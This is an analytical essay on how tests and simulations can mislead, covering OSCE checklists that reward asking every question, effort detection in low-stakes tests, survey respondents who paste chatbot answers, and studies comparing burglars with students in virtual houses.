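*Talk It Out* (Schreurs, Vullers and colleagues, 2025) compared thinking aloud during a demanding verbal test, used to select students, with explaining one's thinking afterward. Five biomedical students at Maastricht did the first and five others did the second. Those who thought aloud during the test spoke more often and explained their reasoning more clearly and deeply, while the others gave shorter and more fragmented accounts. The students who thought aloud also found it easier and more natural than the others found explaining later, although some researchers had expected that talking while handling verbal material would be too much for people.

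The students who talked during the test also scored higher than those who worked in silence. Talking may have helped, but with five people in each group, one or two strong students could account for the difference, and Fox's average makes chance the better guess. Schreurs and colleagues suggest that talking during a test gives more evidence and more authentic evidence, but their results clearly show only that it gives more. Some of the extra speech was students reading the questions aloud, and a fluent account can leave things out as easily as a halting one.

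Candidates can't think aloud while they are talking to a patient, so in clinical examinations, giving them a better memory aid afterwards may help more than improving the instructions. *Uncovering video-based learning processes*, a 2026 study of people learning from videos, found that participants gave the most information when they described their thoughts while watching a replay of where they had been looking. An examiner could replay a recorded consultation in the same way, although a candidate who sees herself make a mistake may start to defend it.

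### Asking everything

In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move through a series of short stations, often five to ten minutes each. At many stations, they question or examine a simulated patient, usually an actor with a script, while an examiner ticks off items on a checklist.

A checklist works well for tasks with one best sequence, such as starting an intravenous line. Chumley argues in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?* that it works badly for diagnosis, and gives the example of two students seeing a patient with a headache. One asks about nausea and changes in vision because something the patient said made her think of migraine. The other asks the same questions because he asks every patient. Both students get the same marks on the checklist, though a doctor watching them could tell which one was reasoning.

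Candidates know how the marking works. In *Fourth-year medical students' experiences of diagnostic consultations in a simulated primary care setting*, students admitted that, to get marks, they asked questions they considered irrelevant to the diagnosis. One said he wouldn't ask about suicide in real life but that in an examination "you should". Another knew which questions to ask but not always why. *Scenes, symbols and social roles*, based on observations of an OSCE, describes a candidate who warned the simulated patient that the interview would be fast and said to answer yes or no. The examiners spent so much time looking at their checklists that they heard more of the performance than they saw.

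An invented station shows how this affects the result. The patient has a headache, the checklist has 20 items worth one mark each, and the pass mark is 12. Five items help tell a dangerous cause from a harmless one, and the other 15 are routine.

| | Five diagnostic items | Fifteen routine items | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate who follows up clues | 5 | 6 | 11 | Fail |
| Candidate who asks a memorized list | 2 | 14 | 16 | Pass |

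One candidate asked every important question and failed, while another missed three of them and passed comfortably. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals*, which concerns dental and medical examinations, raises the same concern that a candidate can collect many marks, miss something essential and still pass.

The second candidate is also responding sensibly to the rules. If a question has a probability $p$ of being on the checklist, and irrelevant questions cost nothing, asking it gains $p$ marks on average. That is worth doing for any question with even a small chance of being there, until time runs out. This is also why it pays to make the patient answer yes or no. Now suppose the examiner deducts $c$ marks for each irrelevant question. Asking is worthwhile only if

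$$p - c(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

If candidates lost half a mark for each question not on the list, a candidate should ask a question only if she thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of being there. That would stop the recitation, but it would also discourage her from asking about suicide when she thinks it unlikely, even though a yes would matter more than almost anything else the patient could say.

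Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) put their result in their title, *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. Chumley's explanation is that checklists mainly reward thoroughness, so experienced doctors should do badly on them because they reach a diagnosis in fewer steps. The title's claim became widely accepted, but Wood and Pugh point out that it rests mainly on two psychiatry stations. They examined 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Ratings rose with training and checklist scores did not at only one station, while both rose equally at 13.

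That is good evidence against generalizing the psychiatry result. It doesn't show that checklists work for experts, because the most senior people in Wood and Pugh's sample were still in training. A fourth-year resident may know more than a first-year without yet having learned to skip steps. A rising score doesn't rule out exploitation either, because residents also become more familiar with OSCEs every year.

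### Faster hands on a surgical simulator

Surgical simulators score candidates automatically, which avoids the problem of distracted examiners, but their designers still have to decide what to measure. *Development of performance and learning rate evaluation models in robot-assisted surgery* describes a simulator that gives a score from 0 to 100 based on the time taken, the total distance the instruments travel, collisions between instruments, excessive force, dropped objects, missed targets and a few other measures. Skilled surgeons tend to work quickly and waste little movement, so time and distance are reasonable signs of skill unless trainees are trying to improve those numbers. Trainees can do that by hurrying or skipping a second look at the tissue, without operating any better.

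Scores can also rise before people have had much chance to become better surgeons. In *Virtual reality suturing task as an objective test for robotic experience assessment*, 38 people attempted the same stitching exercise twice.

| Average | First attempt | Second attempt | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 53.8 | 62.6 | 0.012 |
| Time (seconds) | 325.7 | 260.4 | 0.011 |
| Instrument movement | 510.4 | 440.1 | 0.043 |
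| Missed targets | 9.1 | 5.7 | 0.029 |
| Collisions | 8.3 | 7.2 | 0.474 |
| Excessive force | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.376 |

On the second attempt, participants were 20% faster and moved the instruments 14% less. They also missed fewer targets, so they weren't simply trading accuracy for speed. Collisions hardly changed, and average excessive force rose. A few people may account for that rise, since at least half the participants recorded no excessive force on either attempt. One repetition is unlikely to have improved anyone's surgical skill much, so most of the nine-point gain probably came from getting used to the controls and the exercise. This is harmless in training, but misleading if a hospital uses the score to decide who is ready to operate.

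Researchers can test whether such gains carry over to another task. *Simulation-based training for burr hole surgery instrument recognition* reports that neurosurgical residents who practiced recognizing instruments on a screen improved their scores over three sessions, but did no better in a simulated operation than residents who had skipped the practice. The instruments were basic, so the untrained residents may already have known them. In *Quality over quantity*, a study of 57 people training on a robotic simulator, neither training hours nor the number of repetitions predicted how well people stitched in the final test. Their average scores early in training predicted this better. That is a reason to be suspicious of high scores that come only after many attempts, though the final test was also on a simulator.

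Exploiting a score does the most damage when people keep the habit after the test, as the American Airlines pilots may have done with the rudder. A surgeon who has learned to save seconds on a simulator might do the same with a patient, but none of these studies followed trainees into an operating room.

### What better scoring costs

The most direct way to improve checklists is to remove the items that earn marks without helping the diagnosis. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, tried this with 155 medical students and six cases. Each case had a checklist of about 20 items, and four clinicians chose the ones that distinguished between competing diagnoses. The actors who filled in the checklists were more accurate on the short version, with agreement of 0.84 instead of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The short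 version's items also separated strong students from weak ones better (0.42 against 0.28).

The most important measure, the generalizability coefficient, improved less, rising only from 0.504 to 0.533. It estimates how far scores reflect lasting differences between students instead of the particular cases they happened to get. A shorter list makes marking more accurate, but six patients are still a small sample. The researchers scored the same performances both ways, so the students had no chance to adapt to the shorter list. Once candidates learn that only a few questions count, they may think harder about the diagnosis, or they may keep asking everything to catch those few.

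Frank (2006), in *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, notes that doctors often disagree about what a checklist should include and how much each item should count. These disagreements matter more on a short checklist. If all items carry equal marks, one disputed item is worth 5% of the total on a 20-item list and 20% on a five-item list.

A medical school could instead have doctors rate the whole performance, since they can recognize a well-chosen question. But doctors are expensive, rating takes them away from their patients, and their own opinions affect the ratings. *OSCE rater cognition*, which interviewed examiners in several countries, found that many considered the stations fake and that this belief affected how they thought while rating candidates. A similar remedy for surgical simulators, with similar drawbacks, is to have a surgeon review a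 recording of the exercise before the trainee's time and instrument movement count.

Wan and colleagues suggest marking students' written reasons in important examinations. Staff would have to read every one, or about 2,700 short explanations in a study the size of theirs. Their students wrote anonymously, for practice, and gained nothing from a good reason. But if reasons earned marks, students would have a motive to learn which reasons examiners like, and the explanations would become less useful as evidence of how students think.

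## Low-stakes tests and how missing effort is detected

Some candidates in medical examinations ask questions they consider irrelevant in order to gain marks. When a test doesn't count, researchers worry instead that people won't try. *Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2019) examined how much effort affects scores by paying some students for correct answers. The students were tenth-graders in two US and four Shanghai high schools, and they took a mathematics test made of old questions from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds that governments use to compare school systems.

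### Twenty-five dollars in an envelope

Students had 25 minutes to answer 25 questions. Just before the test, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the US students an envelope with $25 in one-dollar bills and said they would take back a dollar for every wrong or missing answer. In Shanghai, they offered a similar sum in local currency. Students hadn't heard about the money before then, so it could only change how hard they worked during the test, not how much they had studied.

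An earlier working paper with the same title, by Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017), gives results from the first round. The ranges come from analyses with and without adjustment for students' characteristics.

| | US | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 447 | 280 |
| Gain from payment (questions out of 25) | 1.36 to 1.59 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0.20 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.04 |

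Unlike the US gain, the Shanghai gain was not statistically significant. But the Shanghai students came from only eight classes, and the researchers paid either everyone in a class or nobody, so one unusual class could have hidden an effect. According to Gneezy's 2018 entry in a trial registry, the team returned in 2018 and increased the Shanghai sample to 656 students. The 2019 article still reports no improvement there.

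One explanation is that the Shanghai students were already trying as hard as they could. They may also have had little room to improve, since those who weren't paid averaged 20.5 out of 25. Gneezy and colleagues doubt this second explanation, because the largest gain in Shanghai came at the highest-performing school, where students had the least room to improve. A third possibility, which the test scores can't rule out, is that the money didn't interest the students.

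The evidence that US students had not been trying their hardest is better, because it includes how they took the test. Unpaid students faced no penalty for wrong answers, so anyone who cared about the score should have answered every question, but unpaid US students left many of the later ones blank. Payment raised the share of second-half questions that students answered by about 10 percentage points. It also raised the share of attempted questions they got right by about 4 points, so they weren't simply guessing more.

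### What a low score could mean

A student who gets 10 of 25 questions right may have tried them all and been able to do only 10, or she may have been able to do 15 but stopped halfway. Blank answers suggest that she stopped, but she may also have left them blank because she works slowly or couldn't do the questions.

Payment helps to separate these explanations for groups of students. Gneezy and colleagues predicted each US student's score from school examination results and other background information. Students at all levels attempted more questions when paid, but those with predicted scores below about 11 hardly scored any higher. The researchers suggest that these students didn't understand the material. Payment had the largest effect on students with predicted scores near the national average, so unpaid scores in that group understated what students could do. Nobody took the test both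 with and without payment, so the experiment can't show which individuals had been holding back.

The researchers also estimated that the same extra effort would add 22 to 24 points to the US mathematics score on PISA, enough to move the country from 36th to 19th in the 2012 ranking. For this calculation, they raised only the US score. Students elsewhere may not be trying their hardest either, and if they also tried harder, the US would climb fewer places.

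Effort doesn't explain most of the gap with Shanghai in this experiment either. Unpaid US students averaged 10.2 questions right, about ten fewer than unpaid Shanghai students. The 1.5-question gain from payment closes roughly a seventh of that gap, although a larger payment might have closed more.

### Counting answers that came too fast

Most researchers don't run a payment experiment, so they have to judge effort from the test itself. If the test is on a computer, they can look for rapid guessing, which is answering too quickly to have read and considered the question. Motivated students may also guess rapidly when it makes sense to, such as when they have thirty seconds left on an important timed test and want to gain a few marks on the remaining questions. But on low-stakes tests with plenty of time, Wise and Kong found rapid guesses throughout. These guesses tend to be correct about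 as often as random answers.

In 2005, Wise and Kong proposed a measure called response-time effort. A researcher first sets a time threshold $T_i$ for each question $i$. She then compares it with the time $t_i$ that a student took, and marks the answer as considered ($c_i = 1$) if $t_i$ is at least $T_i$, or as a rapid guess ($c_i = 0$) if it is shorter. Finally, she adds up the considered answers and divides by the number of questions, $k$:

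$$\text{RTE} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i$$

A student who makes 6 rapid guesses on a 40-question test has a response-time effort of 34/40, or 0.85.

Researchers often use the result to decide whose scores to trust. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which describes a survey students took for participation credit, sets the cutoff at 0.8. The researchers chose a slightly lenient value because their students, unlike those in most large assessments, didn't have to finish in one sitting, which made the times less reliable. The student with 0.85 would pass this cutoff but fail a stricter one of 0.9.

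A response-time effort of 1 doesn't prove that someone tried. A student who daydreams for a minute and then picks an answer at random is still counted as having considered the question. Response-time effort is therefore an upper limit on the share of questions someone considered, provided the time thresholds are short enough that people who think quickly aren't counted as guessing.

### Where to set the threshold

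Whether a researcher keeps a student's score can depend on the threshold. Suppose the student above gave six answers in under three seconds and four more in three to five seconds. Her response-time effort is 0.85 with a three-second threshold and 0.75 with a five-second one. With a cutoff of 0.8, the researcher would keep her score under the three-second threshold and discard it under the five-second one.

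Researchers have several ways of choosing:

| Basis for the threshold | How it works | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One constant | The same number of seconds for every question | Too strict for short questions and too lenient for long ones |
| Amount of reading | More seconds for longer questions | Ignores how much thought a question needs |
| Average time | A fixed share of the average, such as 10% | If many people guess, the average falls and the threshold falls with it |
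| Gap between two peaks | The low point between a cluster of very fast answers and the rest | Many questions have no clear gap |
| Accuracy | The time at which answers become better than chance | Needs many answers, and works badly on very hard questions |

The quantum computing researchers compared several methods and settled on a fixed threshold of five seconds. *Question Type, Cognitive Load, and CEFR Alignment* (2026) applies the gap method to data from an app for practicing English grammar. The researchers drew a smooth curve through the response times for multiple-choice questions and took its first low point, at 1.04 seconds, as the threshold, which removed 5,662 answers. They suspect that the app's timer and leaderboard encouraged some learners to click mindlessly, in which case the app's design was partly responsible for the guessing.

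A threshold of about one second catches people who can't have read the question, but a learner who guesses after two seconds counts as having considered it. A longer threshold catches more guesses, at the cost of including people who knew the answer immediately. Accuracy gives a rough check on how often that happens. Suppose that guessers get 25% right on questions with four options, people who consider the question get 80% right, and the answers below the threshold are 47% right. If $g$ is the share of those fast answers that were guesses,

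$$0.25g + 0.80(1-g) = 0.47 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \frac{0.80-0.47}{0.80-0.25} = 0.6$$

The threshold would then misclassify 40% of the answers it flagged. This assumes that people who answer quickly because they know the material are no more accurate than others who consider the question. If they are more accurate, $g$ is higher.

Researchers are still trying to improve the choice. In 2026, Holopainen and colleagues studied how often existing methods misclassify answers. *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (2026) approaches the problem using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

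### Questionnaires, odd patterns and discounted guesses

An alternative is to ask people how hard they tried. This works for any kind of test, but it relies on honesty, and students may not want to admit to a teacher that they gave up. They may also infer their effort from how the test went, so those who found it difficult may report having tried less. A questionnaire at the end also can't show when effort fell, and the questions that the unpaid US students left blank were mostly late in the test.

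Person-fit statistics identify answer patterns that would be improbable for someone of a given ability. A student who gets the hardest questions right and the easiest ones wrong may have been guessing, though she may also have copied answers or missed a few weeks of school. These statistics have trouble detecting people who stop trying partway through. If the questions get steadily harder, a capable student who gives up halfway produces the same pattern as a weaker student who can do only the easy half. This confusion was less likely in Gneezy's test because the order of the questions had little to do with their difficulty.

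Surveys often include attention checks, such as a question that tells people which option to choose. A person who picks the wrong one probably wasn't reading. Passing is much weaker evidence that someone was paying attention, because people can read one short instruction and skim everything else. Experienced participants may also learn to look for these checks without paying more attention to the other questions.

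*An Application of Item Response Time* (2006) introduces a model that uses response times to adjust the estimate of a person's ability, which avoids having to discard everything she did. In this effort-moderated model, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = c\,P(\theta) + (1-c)\frac{1}{m}$$

where $c$ is 1 for a considered answer and 0 for a rapid guess, $P(\theta)$ is the chance that a person of ability $\theta$ gets the question right when she tries, and $m$ is the number of options. For a rapid guess, the first term disappears and ability no longer matters, so the guess doesn't affect the estimate.

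Suppose the student with six rapid guesses got 27 of her other 34 answers right. With four options per question, she could expect another 1.5 marks from guessing, for a total of 28.5 out of 40, or 71%. The model in effect uses only the 34 considered answers, of which she got 79% right. This is fair if she guessed because she was bored, but if she couldn't do those six questions, 71% describes her better and the model overstates her ability. Gneezy and colleagues point out that rapid guessing may itself be a sign that a student is unable to answer.

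### When removing guessers spoils a comparison

Discarding people who didn't try can create a difference between two groups that were the same. Random assignment makes groups comparable only when everyone assigned to them is included. If the treatment affects who guesses instead of trying, removing the guessers takes different kinds of people out of each group.

In an invented experiment like Gneezy's, a paid group and an unpaid group each have 60 strong students, who average 16, and 40 weak students, who average 6. Payment makes the weak students work harder but doesn't improve their scores, much as Gneezy found for the weakest US students. Without payment, half of the weak students guess rapidly and still average 6.

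| | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Students removed for guessing | 0 | 20 |
| Average of those who remain | 12.0 | 13.5 |

After the researcher removes the guessers, payment appears to lower scores by 1.5 questions, even though it had no effect, because the unpaid group now has a larger share of strong students. Something similar could happen in an uplift trial if volunteers without a chatbot get frustrated and give up more often. Dropping the people who gave up would leave an unusually capable comparison group and make the AI system look less helpful than it was.

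The same problem affects non-randomized comparisons between schools or countries. In the quantum computing survey, rapid guessing showed up among students in the bottom third by score. Removing the guessers raises the average, but it isn't clear how much it should rise, because guessing may have lowered some students' scores, while others may have guessed because they were weak. In an experiment, it is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and report the filtered result beside it. Researchers can also screen people before assigning them to groups, when the treatment cannot yet have affected who fails.

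### A large effect of payment that did not last

For years, the most prominent evidence that payment raises test scores was *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011), which found a much larger effect than Gneezy's. It combined experiments that had randomly offered some people money or prizes for doing well on IQ tests. Across 46 samples and 2,008 people, incentives raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations in samples with below-average IQ and 0.26 in the others. The result suggested that many low scores reflected a lack of effort.

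One of the studies they included, by Stephen Breuning and William Zella (1978), reported large gains when students in special education received record albums, radios and other rewards. In 1987, a US government investigation found that Breuning had fabricated results in other work. The psychologist Russell Warne began raising concerns about the 1978 study in 2022, and the journal retracted it in December 2024. Retraction Watch's *More than three decades after misconduct ruling, researcher's IQ test paper* (2025) reports that Zella, who had only analyzed the data, agreed with Warne that the study probably never happened.

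Warne writes in RIOT IQ's *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* (2025) that the study supplied almost a quarter of the data in the meta-analysis. RIOT IQ sells an intelligence test, so it has an interest in showing that motivation matters little, but Duckworth and colleagues reached a similar view of their own result. When they removed the study, the effect shrank but remained statistically significant, but all four of their tests now gave strong evidence of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. After they adjusted for this bias, the effect was no longer significant. They retracted the whole paper, as Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) describes.

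After the retraction, there is still evidence that payment raises scores, but the effect looks much more modest. Gneezy's experiment, which didn't depend on Breuning's data, found that a surprise payment raised US students' scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation and did little in Shanghai. The claim that payment helps low scorers most is also in doubt. Breuning's supposed participants were in special education, so his data probably inflated the effect in the below-average samples, and Gneezy found little benefit for the weakest students.

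There is even less evidence about adults. Gignac (2018) notes that only two of the 46 samples consisted of adults, and that for them the benefit may be limited to simple tests of speed. Researchers who offer adult volunteers a bonus in an uplift trial therefore can't use this literature to estimate its effect.

The second part of the retracted paper needed no correction, according to the retraction notice. In it, trained observers watched 15-minute videos of 251 boys taking an IQ test and rated how hard each boy was trying. Boys rated as more motivated scored higher and did better later in life. Once the researchers accounted for motivation, intelligence explained 31% of the variation in school performance, down from 40%. Observers can notice that a child is bored even if he takes a normal amount of time over each question, whereas a response-time threshold would miss him. But they may overestimate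 the motivation of a child who keeps getting answers right.

### Participants who let a chatbot answer

Online participants can now get a plausible answer without thinking, by pasting the question into a chatbot and pasting the reply back. This may take a minute, so a researcher who looked only at response times would count it as a considered answer.

The share of AI-assisted survey responses depends heavily on where researchers recruit. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people across a series of surveys and found shares ranging from under 10% on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The exact rates are uncertain because each condition had few people, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compares seven survey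 studies and finds a significantly higher percentage of AI-generated responses in those run after 2022 than in earlier ones. The earlier studies are a useful control because ChatGPT wasn't available for most of that time, so a detector that flags many of their answers must be making mistakes.

Researchers often rely on weak evidence to spot AI-generated answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers, including 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 of whom said they had seen AI-generated ones. Most of the 44 cited an AI-like writing style, while nine said workers had told them and five used automated detectors. Style is a poor basis for excluding people because a careful writer may sound like a chatbot, and users can ask a chatbot to write casually.

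Xu and Malkin asked people not to use AI and disabled copy and paste. This reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data, perhaps because people who would have pasted an answer typed a careless one instead. Some researchers in the crowdsourcing survey also worried that a warning could give participants the idea of using AI. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, because pasted text appears all at once, without the pauses and corrections usual in composed text. Keystroke records would miss a participant who retypes a chatbot's reply.

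Attention checks may work better against software that fills in a survey by itself. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video-based check, compared with 17% of 240 runs by AI agents. If one respondent in 20 were an agent, agents would make up about one in 100 of those who passed such a check. The check wouldn't catch a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot to answer the remaining questions. Agents may also get better at interpreting videos, so their pass rate may not stay at 17%.

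### Tasks with no response time

Response-time effort depends on a clear minimum time for answering, since nobody can read and consider a 60-word question in one second. Wise and Gao (2017), in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, note that the measure is intended for questions where people must select an answer before moving on. A task that lasts an afternoon or several weeks rarely has this structure. A volunteer in a laboratory may read ahead, return to an earlier step, or wait hours for a result, and there is no clear minimum time for working out why an experiment failed.

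Long pauses are even harder to interpret than fast answers. *Understanding Student Effort Using Response-Time Propensities During Problem Solving* (2026) warns that slow work by a proficient student may reflect careful thought, while a long delay by a weaker student may mean that she is struggling to start or keep going. A researcher therefore has to know how capable someone is before interpreting the delay, which is a problem if the task is meant to measure that capability. Usage logs can show when a volunteer opened a chatbot, but she may have done her best thinking away from it.

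In a long task, low effort may also show up as a failure to try again. A volunteer might follow every step carefully, see the experiment fail, and decide to stop. None of her recorded actions would be too fast, and a determined person might have worked at the same pace up to that point. To find out whether she stopped because she had no more ideas or only because she had lost patience, a researcher could use Gneezy's method and offer an unexpected bonus for another attempt to a random half of the volunteers who had stopped. If many of them then succeeded, the original failure rate would have reflected their persistence as much as their ability.

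## Burglars and students in a virtual neighborhood

A volunteer who tries hard can still be a poor stand-in for a criminal if she lacks a criminal's knowledge. Criminologists can check how much this matters for burglary, because experienced burglars will take part in research. They can't ethically follow a burglar into a stranger's home, so they ask burglars and people who have never burgled to commit mock burglaries, then compare the two groups.

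### A police house and its copy on a laptop

In *New methods for examining expertise in burglars in natural and simulated environments* (2015), Nee, White and colleagues compared six ex-burglars with six postgraduate students, all men. The ex-burglars had each committed several hundred burglaries over at least five years. The students had no history of offending, a condition that ruled out four other volunteers.

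The researchers borrowed a two-story house that police normally used for interviews, because householders were reluctant to let ex-burglars in. They left laptops, phones and wallets around the house. Each man wore a head-mounted camera and touched whatever he wanted to steal. He also burgled a simple 3D model of the house on a laptop, clicking on what he wanted to take. Half of each group started with the real house. The table gives medians.

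| | Real house, burglars | Real house, students | Laptop, burglars | Laptop, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in high-value areas | 58% | 20% | 44% | 37% |
| Items taken | 28.5 | 34 | 39 | 34 |
| Value of items | £4,875 | £3,945 | £4,120 | £3,477 |
| Minutes spent | 5.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.25 |

In both the real house and the simulated one on the laptop, every burglar entered at the back and every student at the front. The burglars used only two routes through the real house, while the students' routes varied more. In the simulation, the burglars' routes were again more consistent upstairs, but the students' routes were more consistent downstairs.

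Nee and colleagues call the behavior in the two settings almost identical, which is true of the entrances, but the table supports a weaker claim about the rest. The burglars took more valuable goods than the students in both settings, though neither difference was statistically significant. They also spent more of their time in high-value areas, but their lead shrank from 38 percentage points in the real house to 7 in the virtual one. The difference in the number of items taken reversed. The researchers suspect that the basic graphics made it too obvious what to steal, which would have helped the students most. In the real house, students had walked past leather jackets in the hallway and hadn't realized that designer bags contained cash and phones.

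Each group also had only six people. When six out of six burglars use the back door, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar burglars who would do so runs from 54% to 100%. In a larger experiment four years later, the share was 52%.

The agreement between settings may partly reflect memory, because each man burgled both versions in one session. In between, he watched a video of his first attempt and explained it to the researchers. Someone who has just explained why he went around the back will probably go that way again. Nee and colleagues recommend that future studies use different people in each setting.

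The burglary of the real house was also staged, a limitation that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The police had lent the building, and a researcher was waiting for the burglar to come back. In Bella's driving study, by contrast, the motorists on the road near Rome could really crash. The burglary comparison tests whether a simulation on a laptop can replace a real building, but not whether a burglar behaves the same way when he could go to prison.

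### Three groups on one street

In *Learning on the job*, Nee, van Gelder and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger experiment with 56 imprisoned burglars, 50 prisoners who had never burgled, and 55 non-offenders. They recruited the non-offenders through a job center and community centers in Portsmouth, England, to match the burglars' social background. The groups were similar in age, ethnicity, income and type of job. Some prisoners had no educational qualifications, but leaving them out did not change the overall findings.

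Participants saw a street of five terraced houses on a laptop. They could look around for as long as they liked, choose a house, enter through the front door, the back door or an upstairs window, and steal up to 159 items. Carrying more items slowed them down until they dropped their goods in the hallway. The researchers told them to treat the task as a real burglary and to remember that someone might disturb them or the police might arrive.

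The predictions came from research on expertise, which finds that practiced people notice relevant cues without trying and follow routines without thinking about each step. If burglary works like this, burglars should scout the street more efficiently and prefer end houses, which are easier to get in and out of. They should use back entrances, where fewer people can see them, and spend more of their time on the main bedroom floor. They should also be choosier about what they take.

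| | Burglars | Other offenders | Non-offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before entering (m) | 115 | 95 | 80 |
| Chose an end house | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Entered at the rear | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| Items taken | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Volume of items (liters) | 258 | 321 | 351 |
| Value of items | €2,571 | €2,597 | €2,927 |

The study included other offenders because burglars differ from non-offenders in more than their experience of burglary. The burglars had broken the law, lived in prison, and met the researchers there. The same was true of the other offenders, so if these differences explained why burglars chose end houses, the other offenders should have chosen them about as often. Instead, they chose much as the non-offenders did. A gap of 73% to 44% between two groups of this size would rarely arise by chance ($p \approx 0.002$), and it is the study's best evidence that burglars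 know something specific to burglary.

The other results are less clear. Burglars covered more ground than non-offenders in about the same time, but the other offenders fell between the two groups and did not differ significantly from either. The number and volume of items showed the same pattern, so general experience of crime could explain part of these differences. For rear entrances, the article reports $p = 0.04$, but its test statistic ($\chi^2 = 5.19$ with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.075.

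Nee and colleagues also report that burglars spent significantly more time on the bedroom floor than on the ground floor, while the other two groups did not. This doesn't show that the groups differed, because a difference can reach significance in one group while a similar difference in another just misses it. The average times imply that all three groups spent between 43% and 45% of their search time on the bedroom floor.

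The way the researchers identified experienced burglars may have exaggerated the burglars' skill. Many experienced burglars have few burglary convictions, so criminal records weren't enough. A prisoner counted as an expert if he met at least two of four criteria and all three researchers agreed. One criterion was how much he seemed to know about burglary, judging by what he said during the virtual one. An experienced burglar who worked clumsily and in silence was therefore less likely to be counted as an expert. The researchers had good reason to ask about experience only afterward, since asking first might have influenced how people behaved. They could have kept that order and had someone who hadn't watched the burglaries decide who was an expert.

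### Televisions that nobody had to carry home

Nee and colleagues expected the burglars to take the most valuable goods, but the non-offenders' haul was worth about €350 more on average, though the difference was not significant. According to the researchers, the non-offenders moved chaotically from room to room and took big, obvious things such as televisions and computers. One non-offender took 116 items, while no burglar took more than 37.

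This was profitable only because of an artifact of the simulation, in which a click picks up a television and dropping it in the hallway counts as stealing it. A real burglar has to get it down the street unnoticed and then sell it. One of the burglars said, "You'd rather not take a TV if you can possibly help it." The medical students who asked irrelevant questions had adapted to the scoring, but these burglars seem to have ignored it and acted as if the limits of a real burglary applied. Judged only by the value of the goods they took, the non-offenders would have seemed slightly more skilled at burglary.

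The explanation is plausible, but the researchers came up with it after their prediction failed. They also looked for a preference for small valuables and found no significant difference across all twelve such items. When they picked the seven items for which the groups seemed to differ, the result only approached significance, and choosing items that way makes a difference more likely to appear. A jewelry box hidden in a filing cabinet provides more direct evidence. Fourteen or fifteen burglars found each of the three valuable items in it, compared with six non-offenders. Even so, about three-quarters of the burglars missed them.

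### Getting burglars to explain themselves

Movement records can show that a burglar chose the end house, but not why. Meenaghan (2020), in *The Development of Dysfunctional Expertise in Burglars*, describes virtual enactment, a method she and colleagues first published in 2018. Sixty-one imprisoned burglars thought aloud while burgling the virtual house, and a researcher then interviewed them about what they had said and done. Many appear to be the same men as in the 2019 experiment, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

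The method is meant to help people describe routines that have become automatic. A burglar may struggle to explain how he picks a house while sitting in a bare interview room, but seeing a virtual street may remind him. Objects in the house also prompted discussion. Participants who found a passport tended to start talking about whether they would take it, and over two-thirds said that identity documents had become more popular with burglars. The simulator's doors opened unrealistically at the press of a button, but even this flaw was useful because it led many men to describe how they really get in and how they check that nobody is home.

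Meenaghan concludes that virtual enactment improves recall and makes burglars more open. Participants who were suspicious at first relaxed and talked more during the session, but people also relax during ordinary interviews. No comparison group was interviewed without the simulation, so the study can't show how much the simulation added.

Sergiou and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual reality-based retrospective think aloud*, had 200 burglars in Dutch prisons scout two virtual neighborhoods through a headset that tracked their eyes. Each man then watched a recording of his visit to one of them and said whatever came to mind. Their comments covered the same kinds of cues that earlier burglary research had found: 85% mentioned the layout of the area, especially who could see them, and 53% mentioned signs of wealth.

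Some men gave different accounts in a short interview than they had while watching their recordings. Asked in the interview what deters him, one said, "Nothing deters me, couldn't care less." While watching his recording, he had said that the neighbors saw everything and that he wouldn't break in there because it was too risky. Sergiou and colleagues take such contrasts as a sign that men watching a recording mention details they leave out of an interview. But the interview always came last, so the men may have kept their answers short because they had just explained everything at length. The interview questions were also about houses and neighborhoods in general, and a man can claim to be fearless and still reject one particular street without contradicting himself. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't measure how much the method added, and they suggest including a group that is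 only interviewed.

Talking may also have affected the timings in the 2019 experiment. The burglars spent about a minute and a half longer in the house than the non-offenders, which the researchers attributed to more persistent searching. But they had encouraged everyone to think aloud, and the burglars probably had more to say. Fox and colleagues found that speaking during a task tends to slow people down.

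### Does a neighbor deter students and burglars alike?

Much burglary research is about prevention, such as whether a streetlight, a warning sign or a watchful neighbor would keep burglars away. Students could adequately stand in for burglars in this research even if they chose different houses and stole different things, as long as the preventive measure changed their behavior about as much as it changed the burglars'.

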